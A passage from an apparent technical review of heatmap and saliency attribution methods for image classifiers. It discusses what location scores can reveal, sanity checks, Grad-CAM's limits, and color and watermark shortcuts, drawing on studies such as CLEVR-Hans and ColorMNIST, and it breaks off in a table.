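These results fit the distinction between showing where a model's evidence is and showing what it is. For the huskies and wolves, location was mostly enough, because a highlighted patch of snow can hardly be mistaken for part of the animal. For the foxes, participants had to know which features of the highlighted areas separated the species. Fel compared the highlighted areas of the two classes using a computed measure that approximates human judgments of similarity. The more similar the areas looked, the less the heatmaps helped, and for the foxes the areas looked similar with every method.

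However, the three tasks also differed in their images, their networks and what the participants already knew, so the correlation doesn't prove that the failure came from missing information about "what". Location can help even when the background is irrelevant. In the leaf task, for example, a highlighted vein or leaf edge may be distinctive enough for a person to work out the rule.

### What location scores can separate

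The value of a heatmap therefore depends on whether the possible explanations of a model's answer lie in different places.

| Question | Can location scores answer it? | Example | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model use the object or the background? | Usually | A climber or the rock wall | The evidence must come from the place that the map marks |
| Does it use a local mark? | Usually | A watermark in a corner | The mark must lie apart from the other cues |
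| Which part of the object does it use? | Usually | A dog's eyes or its legs | Someone must outline the parts |
| Which of two properties at one place does it use? | No | The fur of an ear or its outline | Both properties occupy the same pixels |
| Does it use a property of the whole image? | No | Overall tint, blur or brightness | The property has no location of its own |

Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, provide evidence for the first three rows. Their Segment Attribution Tables summarize heatmaps by named regions. A separate program outlines regions such as "eyes", "rock" or "watermark" in each image. For each region $R_i$, which contains $Z_i$ pixels, the table records the average heatmap score:

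$$\bar a_i = \frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{(x,y)\in R_i} A_{x,y}$$

Here $A_{x,y}$ is the heatmap's score at pixel $(x,y)$. Hinns and Martens take the absolute value of each average, rank the regions within the image and then average the ranks over many images. This saves people from inspecting hundreds of heatmaps. It also helps when a cue's position varies between images, because a watermark, for example, counts as the same region whichever corner it is in.

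To compare object and background, the researchers used photographs of people performing actions in typical surroundings, such as climbing on rock walls or diving underwater. They trained one network on these photographs alone and another on a mixture that also showed the actions in different places. For climbing, diving and fishing, the person scored higher in the network with the more varied training, and background regions such as rock and water generally scored lower. But some reliance on the background remained, since the person was the highest-scoring region in only one of the six combinations of network and action.

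Hinns and Martens tested whether the tables could detect a local mark by training networks to tell horses from zebras, with a watermark in a random corner of some zebra photographs. They then ranked twelve regions on test images that all had watermarks. When 10% of the zebra training images had a watermark, the watermark's average rank was 9.74, close to the bottom. Its average rank improved to 4.98 at 15% and to 2.27 at 25%, where it was the top region.

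The shortcut became visible in accuracy much later than in the heatmaps. When 25% of the zebras in the training set had a watermark, accuracy on images with and without watermarks still differed by only 3.6 percentage points. When all of them had one, the difference was 50 points, and the network classified every image with a watermark as a zebra and every image without one as a horse. Heatmaps can thus reveal a shortcut before it causes many errors, provided that the shortcut occupies its own region of the image.

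Hinns and Martens ranked object parts by their attributions from VGG-16 on 100 photographs of Chihuahuas. The eyes ranked highest with all six attribution methods they tried, followed by the nose and ears. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a part that the outlining program fails to detect ranks last for that image. The program detected the eyes in 99 photographs but the tail in only 37, which favors the eyes with every method.

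Their results for zebras show a limit of this separation. The region named "stripes" ranked only eighth of twelve, behind the ears, head, nose, eyes, legs, mane and tail. Stripes may still matter to VGG-16 more than this rank suggests, because the program outlined only one area as "stripes", while most of the animal is striped, including the ears, head and legs. The regions may also overlap. A high score for the head could therefore reflect its shape, its stripes or both.

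The same ambiguity affects much smaller areas. In a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, a heatmap highlighted the bird's head, especially its black eye and a red stripe. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) point out in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* that this does not show whether the color or the shape of these features was decisive. A sharper heatmap might have excluded the surrounding feathers, but it still could not have separated the eye's black color from its round shape.

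People can also guess wrong about which property matters. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) studied a network that classifies birds by comparing patches of a photograph with patches from its training images. A person might think the important feature of one patch, from a spotted catbird, was its green color, but the network judged a patch of a different color to be very similar. Nauta and colleagues changed the image's hue, texture, contrast and other properties separately and measured how far the similarity fell. Hue was unimportant, while texture, contrast and shape mattered. The highlighted area stayed the same throughout, so this information came from the altered images and not from the location.

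Heatmaps can also look the same for classifiers that use different properties of the whole image. Suppose one classifier outputs 0.25 when a 16-patch image has a warm tint, another outputs 0.25 when the image is blurred, and all patches contribute equally. Both heatmaps then show about 0.016 in every patch. A viewer can at least see that a uniform map is odd, but a map can also look normal. If a classifier measures the tint only in the bright parts of an image, its heatmap for a white cat in a dark room will cover the cat. One way to test whether attribution methods reveal such a cue is to plant it in the training images, as Zhou and colleagues did with blur, hue and brightness.

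### Whether a better attribution method would help

The plain input gradient partly avoids the weakness that the three-model example exposes in Shapley values and integrated gradients. It gives each fur patch 0.0625 in model T, 0.25 in model S and 0 in model M, the same values as hiding one patch, so its unscaled values differ between the three models. But it gives S and the counting model C the same values. The more fundamental limit is that a heatmap has only one number for each location, even when two cues are there. However accurately a method computes that number, readers can't tell from it how much is due to each cue.

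A different remedy is to score groups of patches as well as single ones. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that individual Shapley values cannot reveal synergy, where features are worth more together, or redundancy, where they duplicate each other. Extended versions add separate values for pairs, triples and larger groups. For model T, the full decomposition gives 0.0625 for each fur patch and zero for every group. For model S, it gives 0.25 for all four patches together, and zero for every other group and for each single patch. For model M, it gives 0.25 for each patch, with negative and positive corrections for the groups because the patches duplicate each other.

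Interaction values therefore separate all three models, but they require up to 15 numbers for four patches. They also no longer form a heatmap, because a value for a group of patches has no single location. They still can't distinguish S from C, which respond the same way to every combination of hidden patches and can only be told apart by moving the patches.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline to the image. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

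Bilodeau and colleagues showed that two models can receive exactly the same attribution for a feature even when small changes to that feature raise one model's output and leave the other's constant. The same is true for any other pair of responses. The proof relies on the fact that these attribution methods also depend on how the model behaves far from the image, toward the baseline. Changing the model there can give the feature any desired score without affecting the model's behavior near the image.

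A test based only on such scores therefore cannot be reliably better than guessing. If, for every model that responds to a feature, the test detects the response at least 80% of the time, then for some models that don't respond, it raises a false alarm at least 80% of the time. The theorem assumes a class of models flexible enough to include these cases, and ordinary neural networks meet that condition.

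The theorem describes the worst case, and the methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested ten trained networks per dataset. On images, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at predicting how changing a pixel would affect the output. So were the gradient and two other methods to which the theorem doesn't apply. The tests used single pixels, which are harder to judge than whole regions, and didn't compare texture with shape. But they show that a score can meet attractive mathematical conditions and still be an unreliable guide to how the output changes when the image does. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend specifying the question first, then answering it by running the model on many altered inputs.

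Fel's study also gives little reason to expect that more faithful heatmaps would be enough. A common measure of faithfulness is how far the class score falls as the heatmap's highest-scoring pixels are removed. Methods that did well on this measure were not more useful to the participants, and some of the most faithful were among the least useful.

Changing the unit that receives the score is more promising. Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, use wavelets, small wave-like patterns of different sizes and orientations. A photograph can be written as a sum of such patterns, each with a coefficient that says how strongly it is present at a given place. The researchers compute the derivative of the class score with respect to these coefficients instead of the pixels:

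$$\gamma(z) = \left|\frac{\partial f_c\bigl(W^{-1}(z)\bigr)}{\partial z}\right|$$

Here $z$ contains the wavelet coefficients, $W^{-1}$ turns them back into an image, and $f_c$ is the class score. Each location now has a separate score for each size and orientation of detail. In a photograph of an elephant, the trunk and ears were important, and the method showed that fine texture, medium-sized contours and coarse edges all mattered there. An earlier wavelet method, in *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision* (2023), separated details one to two pixels wide, such as the fur in an animal's ear, from details two to four pixels wide, such as the shape of the ear. For the animal's hind leg, only the overall shape contributed.

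The size of a feature is an imperfect guide to whether it is texture or shape. A zebra's wide stripes are coarse texture, and a sharp outline also contains fine detail. Concept-based methods go further by scoring patterns the network has learned, such as "fur" or "eye".

Scoring the cues themselves would raise another difficulty, because fur and outline nearly always occur together in photographs of cats. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be at once faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning that it leaves no pair of features unranked. Equally accurate models can rely on the same features in a different order, so a correct ranking of fur above outline for one network may be wrong for another trained on the same photographs. Showing a network fur without the outline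 of a cat, or the outline without the fur, breaks the correlation and measures how that particular network responds to each cue.

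## Why outlines and broad coverage in a heatmap do not show shape use

Some researchers take an outline or broad coverage in a heatmap as a sign that the network recognizes objects by their shape. Mishra, Shah and colleagues (2020) interpreted Grad-CAM maps this way in *Learning Visual Representations for Transfer Learning by Suppressing Texture*. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) made a similar inference from maps that followed contours, but they also relied on altered images.

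### Broad maps and thin contours

Mishra and colleagues wanted to train networks that depend less on texture. They smoothed the ImageNet photographs by anisotropic diffusion, a filter that blurs an image except across strong edges. The strength of the blur at each point depends on the coefficient

$$c = e^{-(\|\nabla I\|/K)^2}$$

where $\|\nabla I\|$ is how steeply the pixel values change at that point and $K$ is a constant, here 20. In fur with a steepness of 5, $c$ is 0.94, so the filter smooths almost freely. At an outline with a steepness of 60, $c$ is about 0.0001 and the edge survives. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on the smoothed and ordinary photographs together, then fine-tuned it on the ordinary ones.

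The new network's Grad-CAM maps covered a larger area than those of an ordinary ResNet-50 and included the outlines of objects. Mishra and colleagues took this to suggest that the new network relied less on texture and more on overall shape, and they read the ordinary network's narrower maps as a sign of texture use. In one example, the ordinary network misclassified a photograph of a bird, and its map covered only the body. The new network classified the photograph correctly, and its map covered the whole bird.

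Zhang and Zhu studied adversarial training, a defense against tiny changes to an image that are designed to make a network fail. Instead of minimizing the error on each training image, this method minimizes the error on the worst nearby version of it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell\bigl(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for an image with label $y$, $\delta$ for a change from the set $\Delta$ of permitted small changes, and $\ell$ for the error. SmoothGrad produced the heatmaps by averaging the input gradient over 100 noisy copies of each image. The maps of adversarially trained networks were sparse and followed the objects' contours, even in images whose surface texture had been replaced. The maps of ordinary networks were noisier and followed the contours less closely.

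The two studies thus associate shape use with quite different maps. Part of the difference comes from the attribution methods, since Grad-CAM produces soft blobs and SmoothGrad scores individual pixels. But unless viewers specify in advance what map they expect from shape use, they can see signs of shape both in a map that fills the object and in one that leaves most of it blank.

### The best case for this reading

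A network that uses an object's whole outline should respond to changes anywhere along it, so we would expect its map to trace the outline or cover the object. Both studies also compared two networks on the same photographs with the same attribution method, so the differences between the maps must come from the networks rather than from the photographs' edges or brightness. Both had separate evidence that was consistent with the maps.

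Mishra and colleagues tested their networks on Sketch-ImageNet, a collection of sketches of the ImageNet classes with little or no texture. The ordinary network classified 13.0% of them correctly, a network trained on the repainted images of Geirhos and colleagues 16.4%, and the new network 24.5%. The new network had therefore learned to use something other than texture, though it still got most of the sketches wrong. The test doesn't separate global from local shape, because a sketch of a cat contains both the animal's outline and the contours of its eyes and ears.

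Zhang and Zhu ran tests in both directions. To change texture, they repainted images in the style of random paintings or increased their saturation. At the highest saturation level, a pixel value of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 0.998 and a value of 0.4 becomes 0.002, which wipes out much of the texture but keeps strong edges. To destroy shape, they used patch shuffling. The results for Caltech-256, a set of photographs from 257 categories, were as follows:

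| Network | Accuracy on originals | Repainted | Highest saturation | Shuffled, 4-by-4 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.3% | 16.8% | 20.0% | 51.5% |
| Ordinary, underfitted | 69.0% | 9.8% | 23.1% | 33.4% |
| Adversarially trained | 66.4% | 19.8% | 51.9% | 20.1% |

The last three columns count only images that the network classified correctly before the change. The adversarially trained network, here the one trained against the largest pixel changes of its type, did better when the surface changed and worse when the arrangement changed, as expected of a network that uses shape. The underfitted network is a control because it had ordinary training but is about as inaccurate on the original images. It lost more accuracy than the better ordinary network when images were shuffled, so low overall accuracy may explain part of the adversarially trained network's poor result on shuffled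 images. The adversarially trained network's advantage on repainted images was only three percentage points here, but it was larger on another dataset, Tiny ImageNet (18.8% against 7.3%).

These tests are reasonable evidence that adversarial training increased the use of shape. The maps alone would not be, because they could differ for other reasons. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes in pixels, and a gradient map shows this sensitivity. Sparser maps may therefore be partly a direct effect of the training method, whatever cue the network uses.

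Color could also explain the broad maps of Mishra and colleagues. Anisotropic diffusion flattens fur but largely preserves its color, so the new network may have learned to use color from all over the animal. It would then produce broad maps without using shape, as a BagNet does. A narrow map is also ambiguous, since a network could recognize a bird by the shape of its beak. The new network's maps also stayed diffuse when its answer was wrong and the ordinary network's was right. Mishra and colleagues attribute those errors to a failure to capture the whole object, but the examples suggest that this network's maps were broad in general and that their breadth did not indicate how it had reached a particular answer.

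An outline in a heatmap is weak evidence of shape use if outlines are almost as common for networks that don't use shape. If outlines appeared for 90% of networks that use global shape and 80% of networks that don't, seeing one should raise a 50% estimate of shape use only to 53%. Research on attribution methods gives several reasons to expect outlines and broad coverage even when a network doesn't use shape.

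### Edges that appear whatever the network has learned

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the heatmaps. A network with random weights can't recognize anything, so if its heatmap still looks like the trained network's, the heatmap's appearance doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

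The plain input gradient and Grad-CAM changed as expected. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU on the way back, produced almost the same map throughout. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies this map by the Grad-CAM map. With integrated gradients, a bird was still recognizable in the map after the researchers randomized several blocks of layers. The signs of the scores soon bore no relation to the original signs, but heatmaps often hide this change because they show only absolute values.

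A second test used networks trained on randomly assigned labels. The networks memorized more than 95% of their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still assigned positive scores to most of the digit.

Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp transitions in an image and involves no trained model. The two looked strikingly similar. To explain why, they analyzed a network with one 3-by-3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The derivative of its output $l$ with respect to pixel $(i,j)$ is

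$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

where $w_{km}$ are the filter's weights and $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter is active and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area, the filter is active either at all nine positions around a pixel or at none, so neighboring pixels get the same value. Near an edge it is active at only some of them, and the value changes. The edge therefore shows up in the map even if the weights are random.

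Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel values, as integrated gradients approximately does, can also reproduce the image through the multiplication itself. For a white digit on a black background, the product is zero across the background even if the gradient is random, so the digit remains visible.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the similarity found in these checks may come from the task rather than the method. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so even a random network's map could reasonably highlight it. Photographs with a single centered object might have the same effect. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built images from pairs of ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only one of the two determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random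 network but only the espresso for a network trained on the task. By this test, guided backpropagation does depend on the model, as the plain gradient does.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) makes two further objections. First, Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of heatmaps partly by an index that falls when two maps don't vary together. Pure noise scores very well on this index, so it favors noisy methods. Second, randomizing the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a smooth lake surface, the layers above can't either, so an accurate map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomization. In a VGG-16 with everything above layer 12 randomized, the maps still showed the outline of a fish and the contours of fingers.

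These objections weaken the case for rejecting guided backpropagation, but they also give more reason not to infer shape use from outlines. The network with randomized upper layers could no longer recognize a fish, yet its maps still showed the outline because the lower layers responded to contours. Yona and Greenfeld's argument also implies that a photograph of one centered object, the usual kind in ImageNet, is a poor test of what a network has learned.

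Zhang and Zhu chose gradient methods because these had passed the checks. Grad-CAM had passed them too, so neither study depends on a method that ignores the network altogether. But passing shows only that the maps change when the weights do, and Yona and Greenfeld suggest that this requirement may be too weak to distinguish good methods from bad ones.

### Highlighted areas that the network cannot use

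Grad-CAM can highlight more of an image than the network uses, because it applies a single weight to every position in a feature map. Suppose a feature map has two cells, both with the value 1, and the next layer multiplies the upper cell by 4 and the lower one by 0. The class score is 4 and comes entirely from the upper cell. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives 4 and 0, gets a weight of 2, and assigns a score of 2 to both cells.

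To test this on a realistic network, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a version of VGG16 on ImageNet with some of its connections permanently set to zero, so that the layers after the last feature maps received only the top 5 of the maps' 14 rows. Each cell in those rows draws on a larger area of the image, so only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, had no influence on the output. The network's top-5 accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 90.4% without the zeroed connections.

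The researchers then made test images with two objects of the same class, one of them in the invisible zone. Let $\Lambda$ be a heatmap. They measured how much of it lay in that zone by

$$\mu(\Lambda) = \frac{\|\Lambda_{\text{bottom}}\|_2}{\|\Lambda\|_2}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of squared scores. A correct map would have a value of 0, and a completely uniform map about 0.49. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, which appeared in 2025, gives an average of 0.227 for Grad-CAM on images combined from photographs and 0.216 on artificially generated ones. Six of the seven related methods also highlighted the invisible zone. The exception was HiResCAM, which multiplies each cell by its own derivative and had a value of 0.

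Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that the problem exists before training, for a simple network with one convolutional layer and randomly chosen weights. If the network has $V > 20$ filters, the average Grad-CAM score at any position, including positions that the network can't use, is at least

$$\frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\|m\|_2$$

Here $h \times w$ is the size of the feature maps, $h' \times w'$ is their size after pooling, $\tau^2$ is the variance of the random weights, and $m$ is the image patch at that position. A completely black patch has a bound of zero, and the bound rises with the patch's pixel values. An object can therefore receive a high score merely because its pixels are bright.

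This error can occur only if later layers treat positions differently. ResNet-50 has no such layers after its last feature maps, so the error probably doesn't affect Mishra and colleagues' maps. For VGG-type networks, though, the highlighted area may include parts of the object that don't contribute to the answer. For example, the network might use only a cat's head, but Grad-CAM can highlight the whole cat if the same feature maps are also active on the body.

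### Contrast and brightness

An object's outline is often where an image has its strongest contrast. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether heatmaps respond to such conspicuous features themselves or to what a network has learned about them. The study used photographs of 4,800 cats and 4,800 dogs, and added a watermark, a translucent light logo with text, to some of them. One group of networks trained on confounded data, with the watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. A second group trained on balanced data, with the watermark on half of the dogs and half of the cats, so that it carried no information about the class. A third group trained without watermarks.

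In a separate lightness study, the researchers altered the brightness of whole images from a set of 15,000 animal and 15,000 vehicle images. For the confounded data, they darkened half of the animal images and brightened half of the vehicle images. For the balanced data, they darkened a quarter of the images in each class and brightened another quarter.

The networks had clearly learned different things. The table gives the AUROC, multiplied by 100:

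| Study and training data | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | Test images without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark, confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Watermark, balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| Lightness, confounded | 96.8 | 64.3 | 87.0 |
| Lightness, balanced | 89.2 | 89.1 | 89.6 |

Networks trained on confounded data used the watermark or the brightness as a shortcut, and their performance fell when it no longer matched the class. Networks trained on balanced data performed about equally well whether or not it matched. If heatmaps reflect what a network has learned, they should differ between these two groups.

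Clark and colleagues computed heatmaps with five methods. Two were integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP, an approximation of SHAP that uses gradients. Deconvolution is an older method that traces activity in the network back to the pixels. The other two were variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backward through the network and divides it at each layer among the units that contributed to it. For each image they calculated the relative importance of the watermarked area:

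$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\text{average absolute score of the watermark's pixels}}{\text{average absolute score of all pixels}}$$

This ratio was around 2 for images with the watermark and around 1 for the same images without it, regardless of which data the network was trained on. The watermark covered 12% of the pixels, so a ratio of 2 means it received about 24% of the total importance.

| Method | Variation in RIW explained by the watermark's presence | Variation explained by confounded or balanced training |
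|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 54% | 3% |

The first column of percentages covers all three groups of networks, and the second covers only the confounded and balanced groups. Networks trained on confounded data assigned slightly more importance to the watermark, but the difference was too small to help judge a single map. The highest values came from networks trained without any watermarks. Placing the watermark at random positions gave equivalent results.

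Because the watermark had a fixed position, its absence was as informative to the confounded networks as its presence. If the maps reflected informativeness, the area where it was missing should also have scored high, but the ratio for that area stayed near 1. A simple edge filter, which uses no network, also gave higher values when the watermark was present.

To separate the effects of brightness and contrast, Clark and colleagues reversed the color code, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The picture stayed the same, and retrained networks performed about as well as before. With Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered the importance of the area. Integrated gradients showed the same effect for networks trained with watermarks. This fits the method's formula, because reversing the code changes a bright pixel from 0.9 to 0.1, and with a baseline of zero,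 the same average derivative then gives it a ninth of the importance. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still assigned more importance to the watermark, which is consistent with a response to its sharp edges.

The lightness study extends this result to a cue that has no location. Clark and colleagues represented each pixel by hue, lightness and saturation instead of red, green and blue. They then measured the importance given to lightness relative to the average of the three channels, which could in principle reveal a reliance on brightness that the map's spatial pattern can't. With every method except deconvolution, lightness received a larger share in brighter images and a smaller share in darker ones, and the training data made little difference. LRP-αβ did separate bright from dark images somewhat more strongly for confounded networks. Deconvolution came closest to the desired behavior, because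 lightness gained importance in both bright and dark images only for networks that had learned the shortcut.

A high score for an uninformative watermark can be correct. A network trained on balanced data may use the watermark's pixels to subtract it from the picture and classify the animal better. A network trained without watermarks may respond to one as something new. In both cases the pixels influence the output, but the viewer can't conclude that the network uses them as a sign of the class.

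Clark and colleagues also tested only networks with three convolutional layers, and they did not test Grad-CAM or the plain gradient, the methods behind the maps of Mishra and colleagues and of Zhang and Zhu. Training may matter more in other settings, as it did when Hinns and Martens found that the watermark ranked higher as more zebras had it in training. Comparing networks on the same images may therefore reveal a learned cue that a single map can't establish.

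The equivalent control for shape would be a network known not to use the object's outline. A cat in front of a plain wall has a strong edge all the way around it, so several of these methods could highlight its outline even for that network. A map that traces the outline is informative about shape use only if it differs from the control's map.

### What viewers notice after seeing a heatmap

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied how heatmaps affect people's ideas about a network. They showed 64 participants with a technical background images that a VGG16 had classified correctly or incorrectly. Half also saw heatmaps of these images. For each of 14 new images, all participants named features they thought the network was sensitive to and predicted whether it would detect a cat or a horse.

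Participants who saw heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly, and those who didn't predicted 55.1% correctly (p = 0.045). The maps had a much larger effect on which features people named. Alqaraawi and colleagues divided these features into those a map could highlight on or near the animal, such as ears, legs, fur or outline, and general attributes, such as color, background and image quality. Features of the first kind made up 83.9% of those named by participants with heatmaps and 54.6% of those named by the others.

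This shift could be harmful when a network relies on color or lighting, because viewers may stop considering them. Alqaraawi and colleagues raise this concern but say that their data don't settle it. The percentages are shares of all the features named, so color's share can fall when people mention more parts of the animal, even if they think about color as much as before.

Alqaraawi and colleagues chose LRP partly because its maps highlight contours, which most people in their pilot studies preferred. They used the αβ variant, one of the two methods that kept highlighting the watermark when Clark and colleagues reversed the color code. In the main study, participants who saw these maps mentioned the horse's outline much more often than those who did not, but the researchers did not test whether the network used the outline.

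## Color shortcuts found by recoloring the object

Changing an object's color can reveal that a network recognizes it by color alone, even if the heatmap fits the object perfectly. The clearest examples are in *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021), which uses colored digits and computer-generated scenes of simple solids. The researchers also tried to repair the networks, first by correcting their heatmaps and then by correcting a description of each object's attributes.

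### Colored digits

ColorMNIST is a colored version of the MNIST handwritten digits. In the training images, each digit has its own color, so all nines share a color that no other digit has. The test images have shuffled or inverted colors, which breaks this link. Stammer and colleagues trained a simple convolutional network on ColorMNIST, and it scored 100% on the training images and 23% on the test images. With fully random test colors, a network that used only color would be right about 10% of the time, so this one may have used shape to some extent.

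One test image showed a zero in the color of the training nines, and the network labeled it a nine. Its Grad-CAM map highlighted the zero. The map was accurate, because the misleading color was on the digit's strokes, but a viewer who didn't know the training colors could not have worked out why the network was wrong.

A classifier trained on randomly colored objects can learn to use shape. In the 2025 paper *Through a Steerable Lens*, each training digit had a random color. When the researchers gradually altered an image to change the classifier's prediction to a different digit, the strokes changed but the color stayed almost the same, which suggests that the classifier ignored color.

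How much accuracy a color-reliant network loses depends on how the test reassigns the colors. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) used two classes, one with red images and one with green, and swapped the colors in the test. A network that used only color would get every swapped image wrong, but it would get half of the images right if the colors were random. Swapping is therefore the more sensitive test for reliance on color, while random colors show how well a network does when color carries no information.

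### Gray cubes

The CLEVR-Hans images are more complex. Stammer and colleagues generated them with the software behind CLEVR, a collection of artificial scenes whose objects differ in shape, size, color, material and position. The second part of the name refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's body language. CLEVR-Hans3 has three classes, two of them with a planted shortcut:

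| Class | Objects that define it | Shortcut in training | In the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large cube and large cylinder | The large cube is always gray | The cube has a random color |
| 2 | Small sphere and small metal cube | The small sphere is always metal | The sphere is metal or rubber |
| 3 | Large blue sphere and small yellow sphere | None | No change |

Each class has 3,000 training images, 750 validation images and 750 test images. The validation images contain the same shortcuts as the training images, so a network that relies on these shortcuts does well on the validation images but badly on the test images.

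The standard network, a shortened ResNet-34, scored 99.55% in validation and 70.34% in the test. The task itself is not too hard for such networks, since *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) reports 97.87% for a ResNet-18 on a version of CLEVR-Hans3 without shortcuts.

Most of the errors seem to come from the gray cube. Stammer and colleagues found that the network made many errors on class 1, while the material shortcut in class 2 caused few. A rough calculation fits this. CLEVR has eight colors, so a randomly colored cube is gray one time in eight. A network that classified class 1 images correctly only when the cube was gray, and made no other errors, would score (12.5 + 100 + 100) / 3 = 70.8%. Other combinations of errors could give a similar score.

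The network received images only 128 pixels wide, so the material of a small sphere may have been hard to detect. A network does not necessarily learn to use a cue that predicts the label perfectly.

Stammer and colleagues describe the network's Grad-CAM maps on CLEVR-Hans3 as unspecific and ambiguous. They could not tell from the maps whether the network had learned that each class requires two objects, so a careful viewer would have had reason to doubt the network. ColorMNIST is therefore the better example of a tidy map that hides a color shortcut, though CLEVR-Hans3 is more useful for finding out what happens when someone tidies the map.

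### Training a network to place its heatmap on the object

To correct the maps, Stammer and colleagues added a penalty to the ordinary training error $L_{\text{class}}$:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{d}\bigl(A_{id}-e_{id}\bigr)^2$$

Here $e_{id}$ is the Grad-CAM score of image $i$ at location $d$, and $N$ is the number of images. The mask $A_{id}$ is 1 on the objects that define the class and 0 elsewhere. The constant $\lambda$, set to 10, is the weight of the penalty. In practice a person would draw the masks, but the researchers simulated this step with the exact outlines of the objects.

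The corrected maps showed much more clearly which objects mattered, but test accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 rose only from 70.34% to 70.77%, about as much as accuracy varies between training runs. In one example, the corrected map clearly highlighted objects in the scene, but the network still gave the wrong answer.

The same correction worked better on CLEVR-Hans7, which has seven classes, four of them with shortcuts. Test accuracy rose from 84.50% to 89.26%, while validation accuracy stayed at about 96%. This is possibly because some of these classes depend on several objects, such as a cyan object in front of two red ones. A mask that marks all the required objects could help a network that had overlooked some of them.

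The gray shortcut is probably also weaker in CLEVR-Hans7. Images in other classes can contain a large gray cube if they have no large cylinder, and seven classes provide more such images than three. Stammer and colleagues suggest this is why all their models did better on the three classes the two data sets share.

### Why a mask can correct a corner mark but not a color

Suppose a heatmap has 100 cells and the relevant cube covers four of them. One network uses the cube's shape and another uses its gray color. Both maps have a score of 1 in those four cells and 0 elsewhere, so they match the mask exactly and the penalty is zero. Every cube in class 1 is gray, so both networks also classify every training image correctly, and the training error doesn't favor shape over color.

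A third network uses a mark in a corner cell. Its map has a 1 in the corner, where the mask has a 0, and a 0 in the four cells of the cube, where the mask has a 1. The squared differences add up to 5. Training can reduce this penalty by shifting the network's evidence from the corner to the cube, if the map correctly shows where the evidence is.

A heatmap can also highlight the corner where a mark appeared in training when the mark is absent. In the network that Birchfield trained with a white square in one corner, the highest Grad-CAM score was in that corner for 92% of test images without the square. The heatmap of a blue cube doesn't similarly show that recoloring the cube gray would have changed the answer.

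Hair color is an intermediate case. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) used photographs of faces in which hair color was linked to gender, and the ordinary network's activation maps highlighted the hair. Because the hair and face are in different parts of the image, a viewer can see that something is wrong, and a mask could exclude the hair. However, the map doesn't distinguish the hair's color from its other features.

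In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) compared shortcuts that a mask can remove with one that it can't. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and trained networks to name the item. The shortcut was a colored square in the corner, a particular kind of background or a color cast over the whole image. It matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images and was random in the main test.

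Two of their methods penalized the heatmap, as the correction of Stammer and colleagues does. Another used the mask to cut out the object and trained the network on the cutout as well. The averages show how differently these methods work:

| Use of the mask | Largest average gain in accuracy | Effect on the heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the cutout object | 4.8 percentage points | Modest improvement |
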